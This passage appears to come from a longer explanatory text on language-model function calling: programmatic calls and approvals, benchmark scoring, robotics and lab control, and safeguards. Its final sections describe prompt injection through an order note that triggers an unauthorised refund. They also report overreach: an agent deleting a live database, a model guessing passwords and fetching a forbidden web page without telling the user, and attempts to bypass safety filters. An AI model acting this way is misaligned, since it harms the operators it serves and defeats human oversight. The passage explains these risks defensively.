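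Anthropic gives the same reason and does publish figures, though they come from its own tests. In 2025 it reported that programmatic calling reduced average use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens, while accuracy on an internal retrieval test rose only from 25.6 to 28.5 percent. The current documentation describes a project-management test with 75 tools, where programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38 percent and accuracy stayed the same. On τ²-bench, the customer service simulation, scores didn't change either, but the cost rose by about 8 percent because each turn involved only one or two calls in sequence. Anthropic has little reason to publish an unfavorable result about its own feature unless it is true. JSON would usually be cheaper for the shop too, since most customers ask about one order.

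*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a comparison on workplace tasks, also found that agents used fewer tokens when they wrote programs than when they made direct calls, with similar or slightly better results. But agents that had only a command line did better than both and cost less. This fits the idea that familiar formats help, since models also learn shell commands from ordinary code. However, a command line also lets an agent do far more than a fixed list of tools does, and that may be the real reason for the better results.

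### Running the program and approving its calls

A JSON call can only request something that the runtime offers. A program can also read files, open network connections or run forever, so the runtime needs to execute it in a sandbox, a restricted and isolated environment. Varda and Pai describe a sandbox that has no internet access and lets the program reach only the connected tools. Passwords stay outside the sandbox, and a supervising program adds them to each request. Building this takes extra work, and Anthropic's programmatic calls also don't work with strict schemas.

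Approval becomes harder as well. Suppose the model writes a program that refunds every order in a list of damaged parcels:

```python
for order_id in damaged:
    order = get_order(order_id=order_id)
    issue_refund(order_id=order_id, amount=order["paid"])
```

A member of staff could approve the whole program, but would have to read Python and wouldn't yet know the amounts. The runtime can instead stop at each refund. Anthropic's system pauses the program whenever it calls one of the developer's tools, so the shop can check every call. However, the person who approves refunds may take longer than the four minutes or so that the program waits for a result. The program then reports an error, and the model typically tries again.

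Cloudflare's solution allows longer waits. *How Code Mode works* explains that the runtime records the call that needs approval and aborts the program. After approval, it restarts the same program from the beginning but returns the stored results of calls that have already run instead of running them again, so nobody receives the first refund twice. It then carries out the approved call and continues to the next one.

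This replay works only if the program makes the same calls in the same order each time. A program that depends on the current time or a random number can take a different path on the second run, and parallel calls can arrive in a different order. The runtime then stops with an error. If an employee rejects the third refund, the program ends, but the first two customers keep their refunds unless the shop has written a function to reverse them. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) says that Code Mode is on by default in those portals, which combine several servers behind one address. The company's guide for developers who want these approvals in their own agents, *Create a durable Code Mode runtime*, still calls Code Mode experimental and advises caution in production.

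## How often models call correctly, and how they fail

How closely a runtime has to supervise a model depends on how often and in what ways the model gets calls wrong. Most published figures come from two benchmarks. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which several experiments above used, mainly tests whether a model writes the right calls. τ²-bench tests whether a model solves a simulated customer's problem.

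### How BFCL scores a call

For single requests, the BFCL software parses the model's call and compares it with an answer key that lists the permitted values for each parameter. For the question about order 4417, the key could look like this:

```json
{"get_order": {"order_id": ["4417"]}}
```

For a weather tool, the answer key might permit both "Berlin" and "Berlin, Germany". Checking a call this way doesn't require running the function, but the key's author has to think of every acceptable value. *Switchcraft* (2026) points out that the checker always treats the outer list as alternatives. If a tool took a list of order numbers and the key was `["4417", "4420"]`, the checker would accept either number alone instead of requiring both.

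In other tasks, the software executes the call and checks the outcome. BFCL also contains prompts for which no available function is suitable, so the model should not call anything. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that leading models handle single calls well but still struggle with memory and long tasks.

BFCL tests long tasks with 200 scripted conversations that use simulated services such as a file system, a messaging app and a trading account. Each conversation comes in four versions: basic, with a missing function, with a missing parameter value, and with a very long context. According to *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), BFCL's checker compares the state of the services after each user turn with the state that a reference solution produces. It also checks that the results the model received include those of the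 reference calls.

A model can therefore delete a file, recreate it and still pass. But if it asks for permission before a payment, it fails the turn, because the scripted user never answers. In 322 of the 734 turns in the basic version, the reference solution itself deletes or sends something, places an order or takes a similar step without confirmation.

### How τ²-bench scores a conversation

Shunyu Yao and colleagues, who had introduced ReAct, published τ-bench in 2024. It simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the tested model has tools and a written policy to follow. *τ²-Bench* (2025) adds a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own. If a customer has no mobile data, the assistant may have to talk them through changing a setting on their phone, and the software then checks the state of the simulated phone.

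For the shop and the airline, the software replays a reference list of actions to produce the expected database, as *UniACE* (2026) describes, and compares it with the database after the model's actions. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a second check of whether the assistant gave the customer the required information. In a τ²-bench task based on our customer with the broken mug, the model would pass if the database showed a refund of 24 euros on order 4417 and no other changes, however the conversation went.

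### Scores in 2026

The highest scores below come from third-party lists, namely LLM Reference's *BFCL*, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* and AnotherWrapper's *tau2-bench Airline*.

| Test | Highest score | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL, version 4, overall | 77.5% | April 2026, still first in October |
| Telecom | 99.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 and LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | May 2026 |
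| Retail (possibly the original τ-bench) | 91.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2026 |
| Airline | 76.5%, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | August 2026 |

Models' scores have reached the ceiling on Telecom and are close to it on Retail. Scores on BFCL appear further from the ceiling, mainly because tasks such as web search and memory now make up 40 percent of the overall score and multi-turn conversations another 30 percent.

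In November 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych published multi-turn BFCL scores for two Anthropic models newer than the leaders in this table, along with scores for open models. They also calculated a stricter score, in which a conversation fails if the model makes an unrequested destructive call or harmfully repeats a call. They count a call as destructive if, for example, it deletes data, moves money or reaches other people.

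| Model | BFCL multi-turn score | Stricter score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 36.1% |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model that Salesforce fine-tuned for tool calling, beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the official score of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), partly because BFCL doesn't penalise extra calls. In the basic version, it made 48 unrequested destructive calls, compared with Sonnet's 17.

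Scores on τ²-bench also vary greatly with the settings. Steel.dev lists GLM-5 at 63.2 percent overall, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer, while Codesota's *tau2 bench* lists an unverified score of 89.7 for GLM-5. Comparing two models means little unless both were tested on the same tasks with the same simulated customer.

### Errors at each stage

A wrong result can come from any stage of the exchange between customer, model and runtime:

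| Error | Example from the shop |
| --- | --- |
| Unnecessary call | A customer writes "My order arrived, thank you", and the model calls get_order |
| Missed call | A customer asks where order 4417 is, and the model replies that parcels usually take three days |
| Wrong tool | A customer wants a new delivery address, and the model calls issue_refund |
| Invented tool | The model calls cancel_order, which the shop doesn't have |
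| Wrong or invented argument | The model refunds order 4471, or makes up an order number |
| Misread result | The model gives the shipping date as the delivery date |
| False claim | The model writes "I have refunded your 24 euros" without calling issue_refund |

*PluginEval* (2026) classifies call errors similarly, and counts a request that needs several calls as failed if any of them is missing or wrong. It also separates requests that need no tool at all from those for which one particular tool is wrong. The thank-you message belongs to the first group. A question about the refund policy might belong to the second, since looking up the order could be reasonable but issuing a refund would not.

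*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 mostly older models decide when to call a search tool. With solved examples in the prompt, the models decided wrongly on about 35 percent of the questions that needed no search and about 27 percent of those that did. Current models probably have lower error rates, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 still made 459 read-only calls beyond the reference solutions in BFCL's 200 basic conversations. Some may have been sensible checks, and reading an order twice does no harm, but steps with only extra calls used about 16 percent of the model's input tokens.

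Some models instead fail to make a call. Granite-3.2-8B made none in 120 of the 734 turns. Phi-4-mini apparently never made one, but Kovalenko and Redchych point out that this result depends on the program that reads the model's output, so the model may have written calls in a format the program didn't recognise.

Models often choose a wrong tool when the right one is missing. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 48 unrequested destructive calls in the basic conversations and 104 in those with a missing function. Small models also invent tools fairly often. Kovalenko and Redchych found 464 calls to nonexistent functions in 4,388 logged conversations from six models, about one for every nine conversations. The runtime can easily reject those calls, but a call to the wrong existing tool may go through.

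Misread results and false claims are harder to count. BFCL's multi-turn checker examines calls and states but not the final message, so a model can pass even if it gives the customer the wrong delivery date. If a task requires a refund, the database check in τ²-bench would detect that the refund was never made, but not whether the model falsely told the customer it had been.

### Filling in arguments

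Yu and colleagues built ParamBench to study arguments separately. It has 1,022 tasks based on 81 functions for managing cloud networks. The model is given the function to call and only has to fill in its parameters. A fixed rule sorts the tasks into five levels. Level 1 tasks have simple parameters whose values don't depend on earlier results. Higher levels add nested objects, parameters that are required only if another parameter has a certain value, and values the model must find in the results of earlier calls.

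In a level 5 example, the user reports slow database queries and asks for performance data from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. The model has to copy the database's identifier from an earlier result, translate the symptoms into three metric names and convert the times to UTC, which moves the start to the previous day.

A call counts as correct only if every parameter matches the reference answer. The table gives the percentage of correct calls, first without examples in the prompt and then with three. NESTFUL tests chains of calls, and Seal-Tools is a more general test. Yu and colleagues also changed these tests and BFCL so that the model doesn't have to choose a tool.

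| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ParamBench | 29.4 → 34.5 | 32.4 → 41.3 |
| NESTFUL | 33.4 → 42.0 | 28.2 → 32.0 |
| Seal-Tools | 76.8 → 79.8 | 76.4 → 79.6 |
| BFCL | 53.5 → 63.8 | 5.7 → 61.6 |

Even on ParamBench, both models got most individual values right, scoring between 76 and 81 percent on a measure that gives partial credit for each field. But if a call has five parameters and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right in only about 33 percent of calls (0.8⁵).

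Some errors are probably matters of convention. GPT-5.4's 5.7 percent on BFCL came from output that the software couldn't parse, and three examples fixed most of that. The hardest ParamBench tasks may also contain wrong reference answers. A pipeline generated the answers from the function definitions, and the checks Yu and colleagues describe for these tasks cover required fields, the schema and the difficulty label, but not whether the values are right. Since wrong calls rarely break the schema, these checks would miss most errors in the answers.

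Even so, after ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B filled in 85 percent of level 1 calls correctly but none at level 5. Training it on answers selected by the probe described earlier, and using the probe to choose among several attempts, raised accuracy at level 5 to about 12 percent. Finding the right value in a long record is thus a much larger part of the remaining problem than following the rules of brackets and quotes, which models could most easily learn from source code.

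### When there are many tools

A longer list of tools gives the model more names to confuse. In a test by Patel and colleagues, 128 tool definitions lowered accuracy with JSON only slightly, so the effect may be small for large models.

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWeave*, tested a much smaller model, Hammer2.1 with 1.5 billion parameters. They took 48 BFCL tasks and added unrelated functions until each had 16. A separate program, the router, then shortened the list before the model saw it:

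| Tools the model saw | Average number | Tasks that kept all the original functions | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 16 | 100% | 0 of 48 |
| Random selection | 8 | 10% | 0 of 48 |
| Most similar to the request | 8 | 67% | 0 of 48 |
| AgentWeave's selection | 4.8 | 54% | 6 of 48 |

Singla and colleagues conclude only that the selection of tools can affect a model's calls, and even this result is hard to interpret. AgentWeave may have performed better because its lists were shorter than the others, rather than because of which tools they contained. Strangely, a model trained for function calling also failed all 32 tasks in which the similarity search had kept every original function, so something else in the setup may have caused many of the failures.

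Routing can also fail because the search misses the right tool. Suppose the search finds the right tool for 90 percent of requests, and the model then makes the right call 95 percent of the time. Together they succeed in 85.5 percent of cases, so the search helps only if the model would do worse than that with the full list. When the search misses, the model lacks the function it needs, as in BFCL's missing-function conversations, where models often used a destructive function instead. Anthropic's better results with tool search, mentioned in the previous section, may be partly because its model can search again.

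Chen and colleagues retrieve solved examples instead of tools, to help the model decide whether to call at all. An ordinary similarity search can mislead the model. For the question "What kind of weather do you like?", which needs no call, the search may find a request for tomorrow's forecast, which does. They therefore trained the search to prefer similar examples that need the same decision. With one of the search models, correct decisions rose from 64.5 to 67.1 percent on questions that needed no search and from 73.0 to 74.4 percent on those that did. These gains are small, and the method doesn't help the model choose among hundreds of tools.

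### Succeeding every time

A shop's assistant gets the same kinds of request every day, so one success is not enough. τ-bench introduced a measure for this, pass^k, which is the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. With a success rate of 0.9, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸ = 0.43. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k.)

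For a benchmark of N tasks, where pᵢ is the success rate on task i,

pass^k = (1/N) Σ pᵢᵏ

The average success rate therefore doesn't determine pass^8:

| Success rates on 100 tasks | pass^1 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on every task | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 100% on 80 tasks, 50% on 20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 100% on 90 tasks, 0% on 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last case is by far the easiest for a shop to handle, because the shop can find out which requests fail and send them to its staff.

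Real models seem to lie between these extremes. Kovalenko and Redchych ran Claude Haiku 5.5 twice on BFCL's 800 multi-turn conversations, the second time with extra notes in the tool definitions that made no measurable difference. By their figures, it passed 393 conversations in the first run, 387 in the second, and 333 in both. If every conversation had the same chance of success, the model would have passed only about 190 in both runs. Its failures are therefore largely consistent, although 114 conversations passed in one run and failed in the other.

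### Errors that add up, and recovery

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single task. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.95, it completes all ten without a mistake 60 percent of the time. But the model can repair a mistaken step, unlike a failed attempt in pass^k. If it repairs half of its mistakes, the success rate rises to 0.975¹⁰, or 78 percent.

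Recovery depends on useful feedback. In Bensal and colleagues' experiment, models not yet trained on reflection corrected only about 3 to 17 percent of their wrong calls on a second try. Those models were small and had to work out what was wrong without a specific error message like the one from the shop's refund function. In BFCL's basic conversations, 86 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's calls failed, yet it passed 143 of the 200 conversations. This suggests that it often recovers, though the errors may have been concentrated in the 57 conversations it failed.

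When a wrong call runs without an error, nothing prompts the model to try again, though the internal warning signals discussed earlier might help catch some of these mistakes before the call runs.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Benchmarks contain errors too. The VectraYX test, for example, gave credit for merely mentioning a tool. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed the records of 496 tasks and decided whether the model had done what the user wanted. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of 200 tasks in BFCL and 11 of 112 in the Retail part of τ²-bench.

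Many disputed failures in BFCL arose because the checker compared the whole state of a service and counted a difference in punctuation or in an irrelevant field as an error. The checker could also end a conversation before the model could correct itself in a later turn. The paper doesn't report how many of the 40 verdicts wrongly failed the model and how many wrongly passed it, so we can't correct a BFCL score by adding 20 points.

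For τ²-bench, eight of the 11 disputed verdicts were failures that the experts would have passed. In one, a customer cancelled two flights and asked what the others cost. The model correctly answered 708 dollars (402 + 306), but the checker looked for the text "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling. The paper describes this as a Retail task, although it is an airline task. If the checker rejects correct work on about 7 percent of Retail tasks, the 91.9 percent in the table above may already be close to the highest possible score.

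Some of the audit's judgements are debatable. In one case it counts as a wrong pass, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the model handed the conversation to a human without returning anything. But the expected database was also unchanged, so the task's author may have intended the model to refuse. The audit also comes from researchers at Stanford University and the company CoreThink AI, who propose their own benchmark as an improvement. *Forethought* (2026), which uses corrected BFCL scores to evaluate a new system, describes what seems to be the same review, with three annotators and about 89 hours of work. It doesn't claim that the annotators were independent of the system's development.

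Benchmark scores can vary widely between runs when a language model is the judge. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, in which a model writes the criteria for each task and judges the result, 23 times with the same settings. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. This is roughly the range you would expect if each of the 95 tasks independently had a 69 percent chance of success, so a difference of a few points between two single runs means very little.

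*MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the latest release of τ²-bench contains more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks, which makes older scores hard to compare with new ones. In December 2025, the maintainers of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results because its prompt contained examples from the test. They have since stopped adding new models while they work on measuring reliability.

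## Calls that move robots and laboratory equipment

The wrong calls in these benchmarks changed only simulated databases. A function call can also move a robot arm or run a laboratory pump, and a wrong call could then break a mug or ruin a sample.

### From a call to a motion

Suppose the shop buys a robot arm for its warehouse and gives the model a tool named pick(object). To pack a replacement for the broken mug, the model writes a call to pick with the argument "blue mug". The runtime passes the call to the robot's software. A vision program locates the mug in the camera image, a motion planner computes a path for the arm, and a controller uses sensors in the joints to adjust the motors, typically hundreds of times a second. If a laboratory pump has a tool named dispense(volume), its controller converts the volume into motor steps and can reject a volume larger than the syringe holds.

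Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming* uses the same loop as the shop's assistant. Its example declares a function named navigate, whose only parameter is a destination name. The developer marks the function as blocking, so the model waits for the robot to arrive before choosing the next step.

A language model is too slow to replace the controller. In Google's service, it receives at most one video frame per second, and a humanoid robot could fall over between two frames. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) control the robot more directly. They take camera images and an instruction and output movements instead of function names. Developers train them largely on recordings of robots doing tasks. Even a VLA usually relies on a controller. In *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts one of Google's VLAs to a humanoid, the model sets the arm and hand positions, walking speed and direction for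 the next 1.6 seconds. A separate controller turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.

Some general models can now write movements as numbers too. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) found that OpenAI's model followed navigation instructions in 92 percent of cases. It was much worse at coordinating a robot's fingers around an object. Even when it shared control with a VLA, it succeeded in only 48 percent of the gripper tasks tested and in five of ten trials with a more dexterous hand. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting scores near the maximum on many separate benchmarks when the model had well-designed software around it and enough time. It still lists recovery from failures, cost and safety as problems.

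### Code as Policies

Before OpenAI sold function calling, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a model trained on code write programs for robots. They used OpenAI's Codex without any further training. The prompt named the available functions for perception and motion, and gave a few instructions as comments, each followed by matching code. For the instruction to move a coke can a bit to the right, the paper gives this program (the comments are new):

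```python
# Reach for the can until it is between the fingers
while not obj_in_gripper("coke can"):
    robot.move_gripper_to("coke can")
# Grip it and note where the gripper is
robot.close_gripper()
pos = robot.gripper.position
# Move 0.1 to the right at the same height, then let go
robot.move_gripper(pos.x, pos.y+0.1, pos.z)
robot.open_gripper()
```

The loop alternates between looking and moving, so the arm can try again if somebody moves the can. The instruction contains no number, so the model had to choose 0.1 for "a bit". A planner that lists steps in ordinary language would need a ready-made skill for moving things slightly to the right.

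The program never checks whether the grip held or whether a glass is in the way, and its loop never ends if the arm can't reach the can. Before running a program, the software rejected import statements, certain special variables, and calls that execute further code, but these checks protect only the computer, not people near the robot.

Liang and colleagues demonstrated the method on real robots, including one in a kitchen, but measured success only in simulation, with 50 trials per task. They compared it with CLIPort, a model trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in words:

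| Simulated tasks with blocks and bowls | CLIPort | Plan in words | Program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several steps, familiar instructions and details | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Several steps, new instructions and details | 0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Exact positions, familiar instructions and details | 97.3% | – | 89.3% |
| Exact positions, new instructions and details | 0.01% | – | 62.0% |

The programs performed far better on new tasks than CLIPort did. The planner couldn't attempt tasks that required exact positions because its steps contained no coordinates.

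It is harder to say how much training on code contributed. On 37 robot programming problems, the larger Codex model solved 81 percent and a text model with 175 billion parameters solved 68 percent, a difference of about five problems. The smaller Codex model solved 54 percent. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the Codex models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of code from that of size. The problems also tested writing functions, which is only part of what a model does when it chooses and calls functions on a robot.

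Liang and colleagues assumed that the robot could carry out every instruction. SayCan, an earlier Google system described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), estimated this for each step. It had a fixed list of trained skills and chose the one with the highest score:

score(skill) = P(skill's description | instruction) × P(success | current state)

SayCan's language model estimates the probability that a skill would help with the request, and a value function learned from attempts at the skills estimates the probability that it would succeed. SayCan multiplies the two to score each skill. Suppose someone asks the robot to clean up a spill, but no sponge is in sight. With invented numbers, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "find a sponge" 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. SayCan can therefore reject a sensible step that is currently impossible,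 but unlike a program, it can't invent a new skill.

### Chemistry by function call

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Daniil Boiko and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes Coscientist, which did something similar in a chemistry laboratory. GPT-4 could search the web, read instrument documentation, run Python and start experiments. Its main instrument was a liquid-handling robot with a module that heats and shakes samples, though people still moved the sample plates by hand. The researchers asked for two well-known reactions that join carbon fragments with a palladium catalyst. The system looked up suitable conditions, chose among the available chemicals, calculated volumes and wrote the robot's program. It first used a wrong function name for the heating module, then found the right one in the documentation. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions had produced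 the intended substances.

In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools. The resulting system, ChemCrow, planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts. Such systems seem to have spread slowly, at least in catalysis. According to the review *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, most studies there are still proofs of concept, with narrow tasks, carefully chosen tools and a lot of human oversight.

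Laboratory robots are well suited to function calls because the wells in a plate have fixed positions, which makes them much more predictable than a warehouse shelf. If someone has loaded the right plate, a well number and a volume describe the action almost completely.

### Gemini Robotics: one model calls another

Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that a planning model watches video, talks to people and breaks a task into steps. It then calls a vision-language-action model (VLA) or a navigation function as a tool. In one demonstration, it used the functions of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack. When the tool is a VLA, the argument can be an instruction in plain language, such as "put the mug in the box". Checking the argument against a schema can confirm that it is a string,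 but not that the VLA will carry it out correctly.

The VLA's skill limits what a correct call can achieve. These are some of Google's own figures for the version of July 2026, as reported in Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*:

| Task | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Insert parts precisely, with a two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Pick an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
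| Pick an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |

A planner that always made the correct function call would still fail more than half the time on objects on the floor, unless it detected each failure and retried.

Version 2.5 followed in November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot in Hungary and Germany in which a humanoid robot took metal brackets from boxes and sorted them into trays in the order each car needed. Google DeepMind reports a success rate of 96 percent. If that is the rate per bracket, the robot would fill a tray of ten without a mistake only about 66 percent of the time (0.96¹⁰). UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, warned that the remaining 4 percent will be difficult.

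### Project Fetch

Anthropic tested whether Claude could program an unfamiliar robot. In the first round of *Project Fetch* (2025), it divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, only one of which had Claude. Both teams had to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, and the team with Claude took about half as long. In the second round, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher connected the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and the move to each new task.

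On the four tasks that both human teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361. Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The tasks mostly involved connecting to sensors and writing software, such as a program to detect the ball. This work is close to the programming that models learn from code, so the speed is little evidence of physical skill.

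Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot dog behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough. People using a hand controller managed it after some practice. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do it with more time and better supporting software, since a more experienced researcher wrote a working program.

### Why physical calls are different

A shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but a program that controls a robot or laboratory equipment can't undo a broken mug or a chemical reaction. Rerunning an interrupted program from stored results, as Cloudflare's system does, is also unsafe with physical equipment, because a mug may have moved while the program waited for someone to approve the next step.

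The model also has less information about the state of the world. A database record shows whether a refund went through, while a robot's software may return "success" because the arm finished its movement, even though the mug slipped out of the gripper. Cameras help, but Hansen and Xu report that their planning model, choosing among five levels, judged a task's progress correctly only 57.4 percent of the time. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and other input, identifies the main obstacle as the mismatch between code, which consists of exact symbols, and physical actions, which are continuous and uncertain.

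Robots also need to act at the right moment. Hansen and Xu's model was off by 0.96 seconds on average when it had to find the moment something happened in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. A jug that pours 50 millilitres a second would add 48 millilitres in that time. Google's model doesn't respond to video frames alone, so the developer guide recommends sending a frame with a short question every second. A person walking at normal speed covers more than a metre between questions.

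A valid call can also be dangerous, depending on the machine's surroundings. Dispensing 5 millilitres of water into an empty beaker is harmless, but adding it to concentrated sulphuric acid can make the acid boil and spatter, even though the function name and arguments are the same and the pump stays within its limits.

### Testing physical judgement

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model recognises such dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first and also tested constitutions, which are written rules for how a robot's model should behave. Automatically revising one constitution raised the model's agreement with the benchmark from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. In a later version, the model must decide which objects the robot may lift, given a weight limit for each arm.

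ASIMOV-Agentic is closer to function calling. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores.

The newest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, disguises dangerous requests as acceptable ones. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot in version 2.5, resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for the earlier planning model. UA.News gives 98.8 and 73.5 percent for what appears to be the same comparison, so the two reports may use different measures. If the test used the 1,500 prompts that UA.News mentions, Argon would have failed on about 18 by UA.News's figure and 7 or 8 by Infobae's. Both sets of figures come from the company. A model that refused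 every request would also get a perfect score on dangerous ones, so the model needs to be tested on matching harmless requests too.

Google DeepMind also says that when people were nearby, version 2.5 completed tasks safely 43 percent more often than before. Without the starting rate, we can't tell how large the improvement was. It could be a rise from 20 to 29 percent or from 60 to 86 percent.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

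In Google's tests, the planning model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and restarted it once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". People near the robot therefore need protection that works even if the model fails to detect them.

Industrial robots have several such protections. The controller can limit the robot's speed, force and reach, even if the call specifies higher values. A laser scanner can slow or stop the robot when someone enters its area. An emergency stop button acts through a separate safety circuit, so it works even if the runtime has crashed. Laboratory equipment has similar protections, such as a cutoff that turns off a heater above a set temperature and a lock that keeps a centrifuge lid closed while the rotor spins.

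Stopping can also be dangerous. A humanoid that loses power may fall on someone, and a chemical reaction can keep heating up after the pump stops. Engineers therefore have to work out a safe way to stop for each machine and task. Limiting a robot's force also doesn't prevent it from picking up a cup of acid instead of a cup of water. The most reliable way to keep a laboratory robot from using the wrong chemical may be to keep that chemical out of its reach.

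## Harmful calls and the safeguards against them

Most function calls reach other software, where there is no laser scanner or emergency stop. The nearest equivalent is a set of permissions that the runtime and the services behind it enforce. A model can lose a shop money through refunds only if it has access to issue_refund. If it does, it can cause losses by making a mistake, being manipulated, or doing more than anyone authorized.

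### Error, manipulation and overreach

The ordinary errors of the last two sections need no bad intent from anyone. In manipulation, an outsider places text where the model will read it, and the model acts on it. In overreach, the model pursues the task it was given by means that nobody authorised. In all three cases, the model's permissions largely determine the damage:

| Cause | Example from the shop | With broad permissions | With narrow permissions |
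| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error | The model writes 240 euros instead of 24 | The customer gets 216 euros too much | The refund function rejects the amount |
| Manipulation | A note in an order asks for a refund | The shop pays whatever the note demands | The shop loses at most the price of that order |
| Overreach | After a rejected refund, the model tries again with an employee's password from a file | The model can do anything the employee can | The model can't reach the file |

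In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. It is hard to say whether this was an error or overreach, but denying the agent access to the live database would prevent the deletion in either case.

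On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The models were supposed to attack something in these tests, so the fault lay largely in the tests' boundaries.

The system card for Claude Opus 5, the report that Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, describes smaller cases. The company monitored its own staff's use of the model and some of its evaluations. In one case, a near-final version fetched a web page with a command-line program, although its instructions forbade this, and didn't tell the user. An earlier version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions. Even at that low rate, there could be dozens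 of attempts a day on a service that generates a million completions daily.

### A refund request in an order note

Suppose a customer asks where order 4417 is, and the order's note field contains a request to refund 500 euros. When the runtime executes get_order, the model receives the note in the same string as the shop's standing instructions and the customer's question.

A marker in the string shows where the tool result begins, and the model learns in training to treat what follows as information. But the marker is only another token that shifts the probabilities of what the model writes next. The customer's question and the note are both requests to the shop, and the model has no separate input for text that it must not obey. If the note makes a call to issue_refund likely enough, the model writes one. The call is valid JSON and concerns an order that belongs to the logged-in customer,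 so a simple permission check would allow it.

This is prompt injection, which the US standards institute NIST also calls agent hijacking. Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent.

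A dishonest customer might write the note because the assistant would refuse a direct request, whereas text in an order record looks as if it came from the shop. A courier or marketplace seller whose remarks end up in the record could also write it. Anthropic points out that one hidden instruction on a public web page can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim.

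The customer may notice nothing unusual. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, finds that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a legitimate part of its task, and that it still completed the user's own task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs. In the shop example, the customer would get the right delivery date, and the shop would find the refund in its accounts later, if at all.

Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the security company Gray Swan, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Training on code may contribute to this weakness, since code usually specifies what a machine should do, but this is only a guess. A model could equally have learned the weakness from system prompts and tool definitions during fine-tuning.

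### Deceptive tools and borrowed authority

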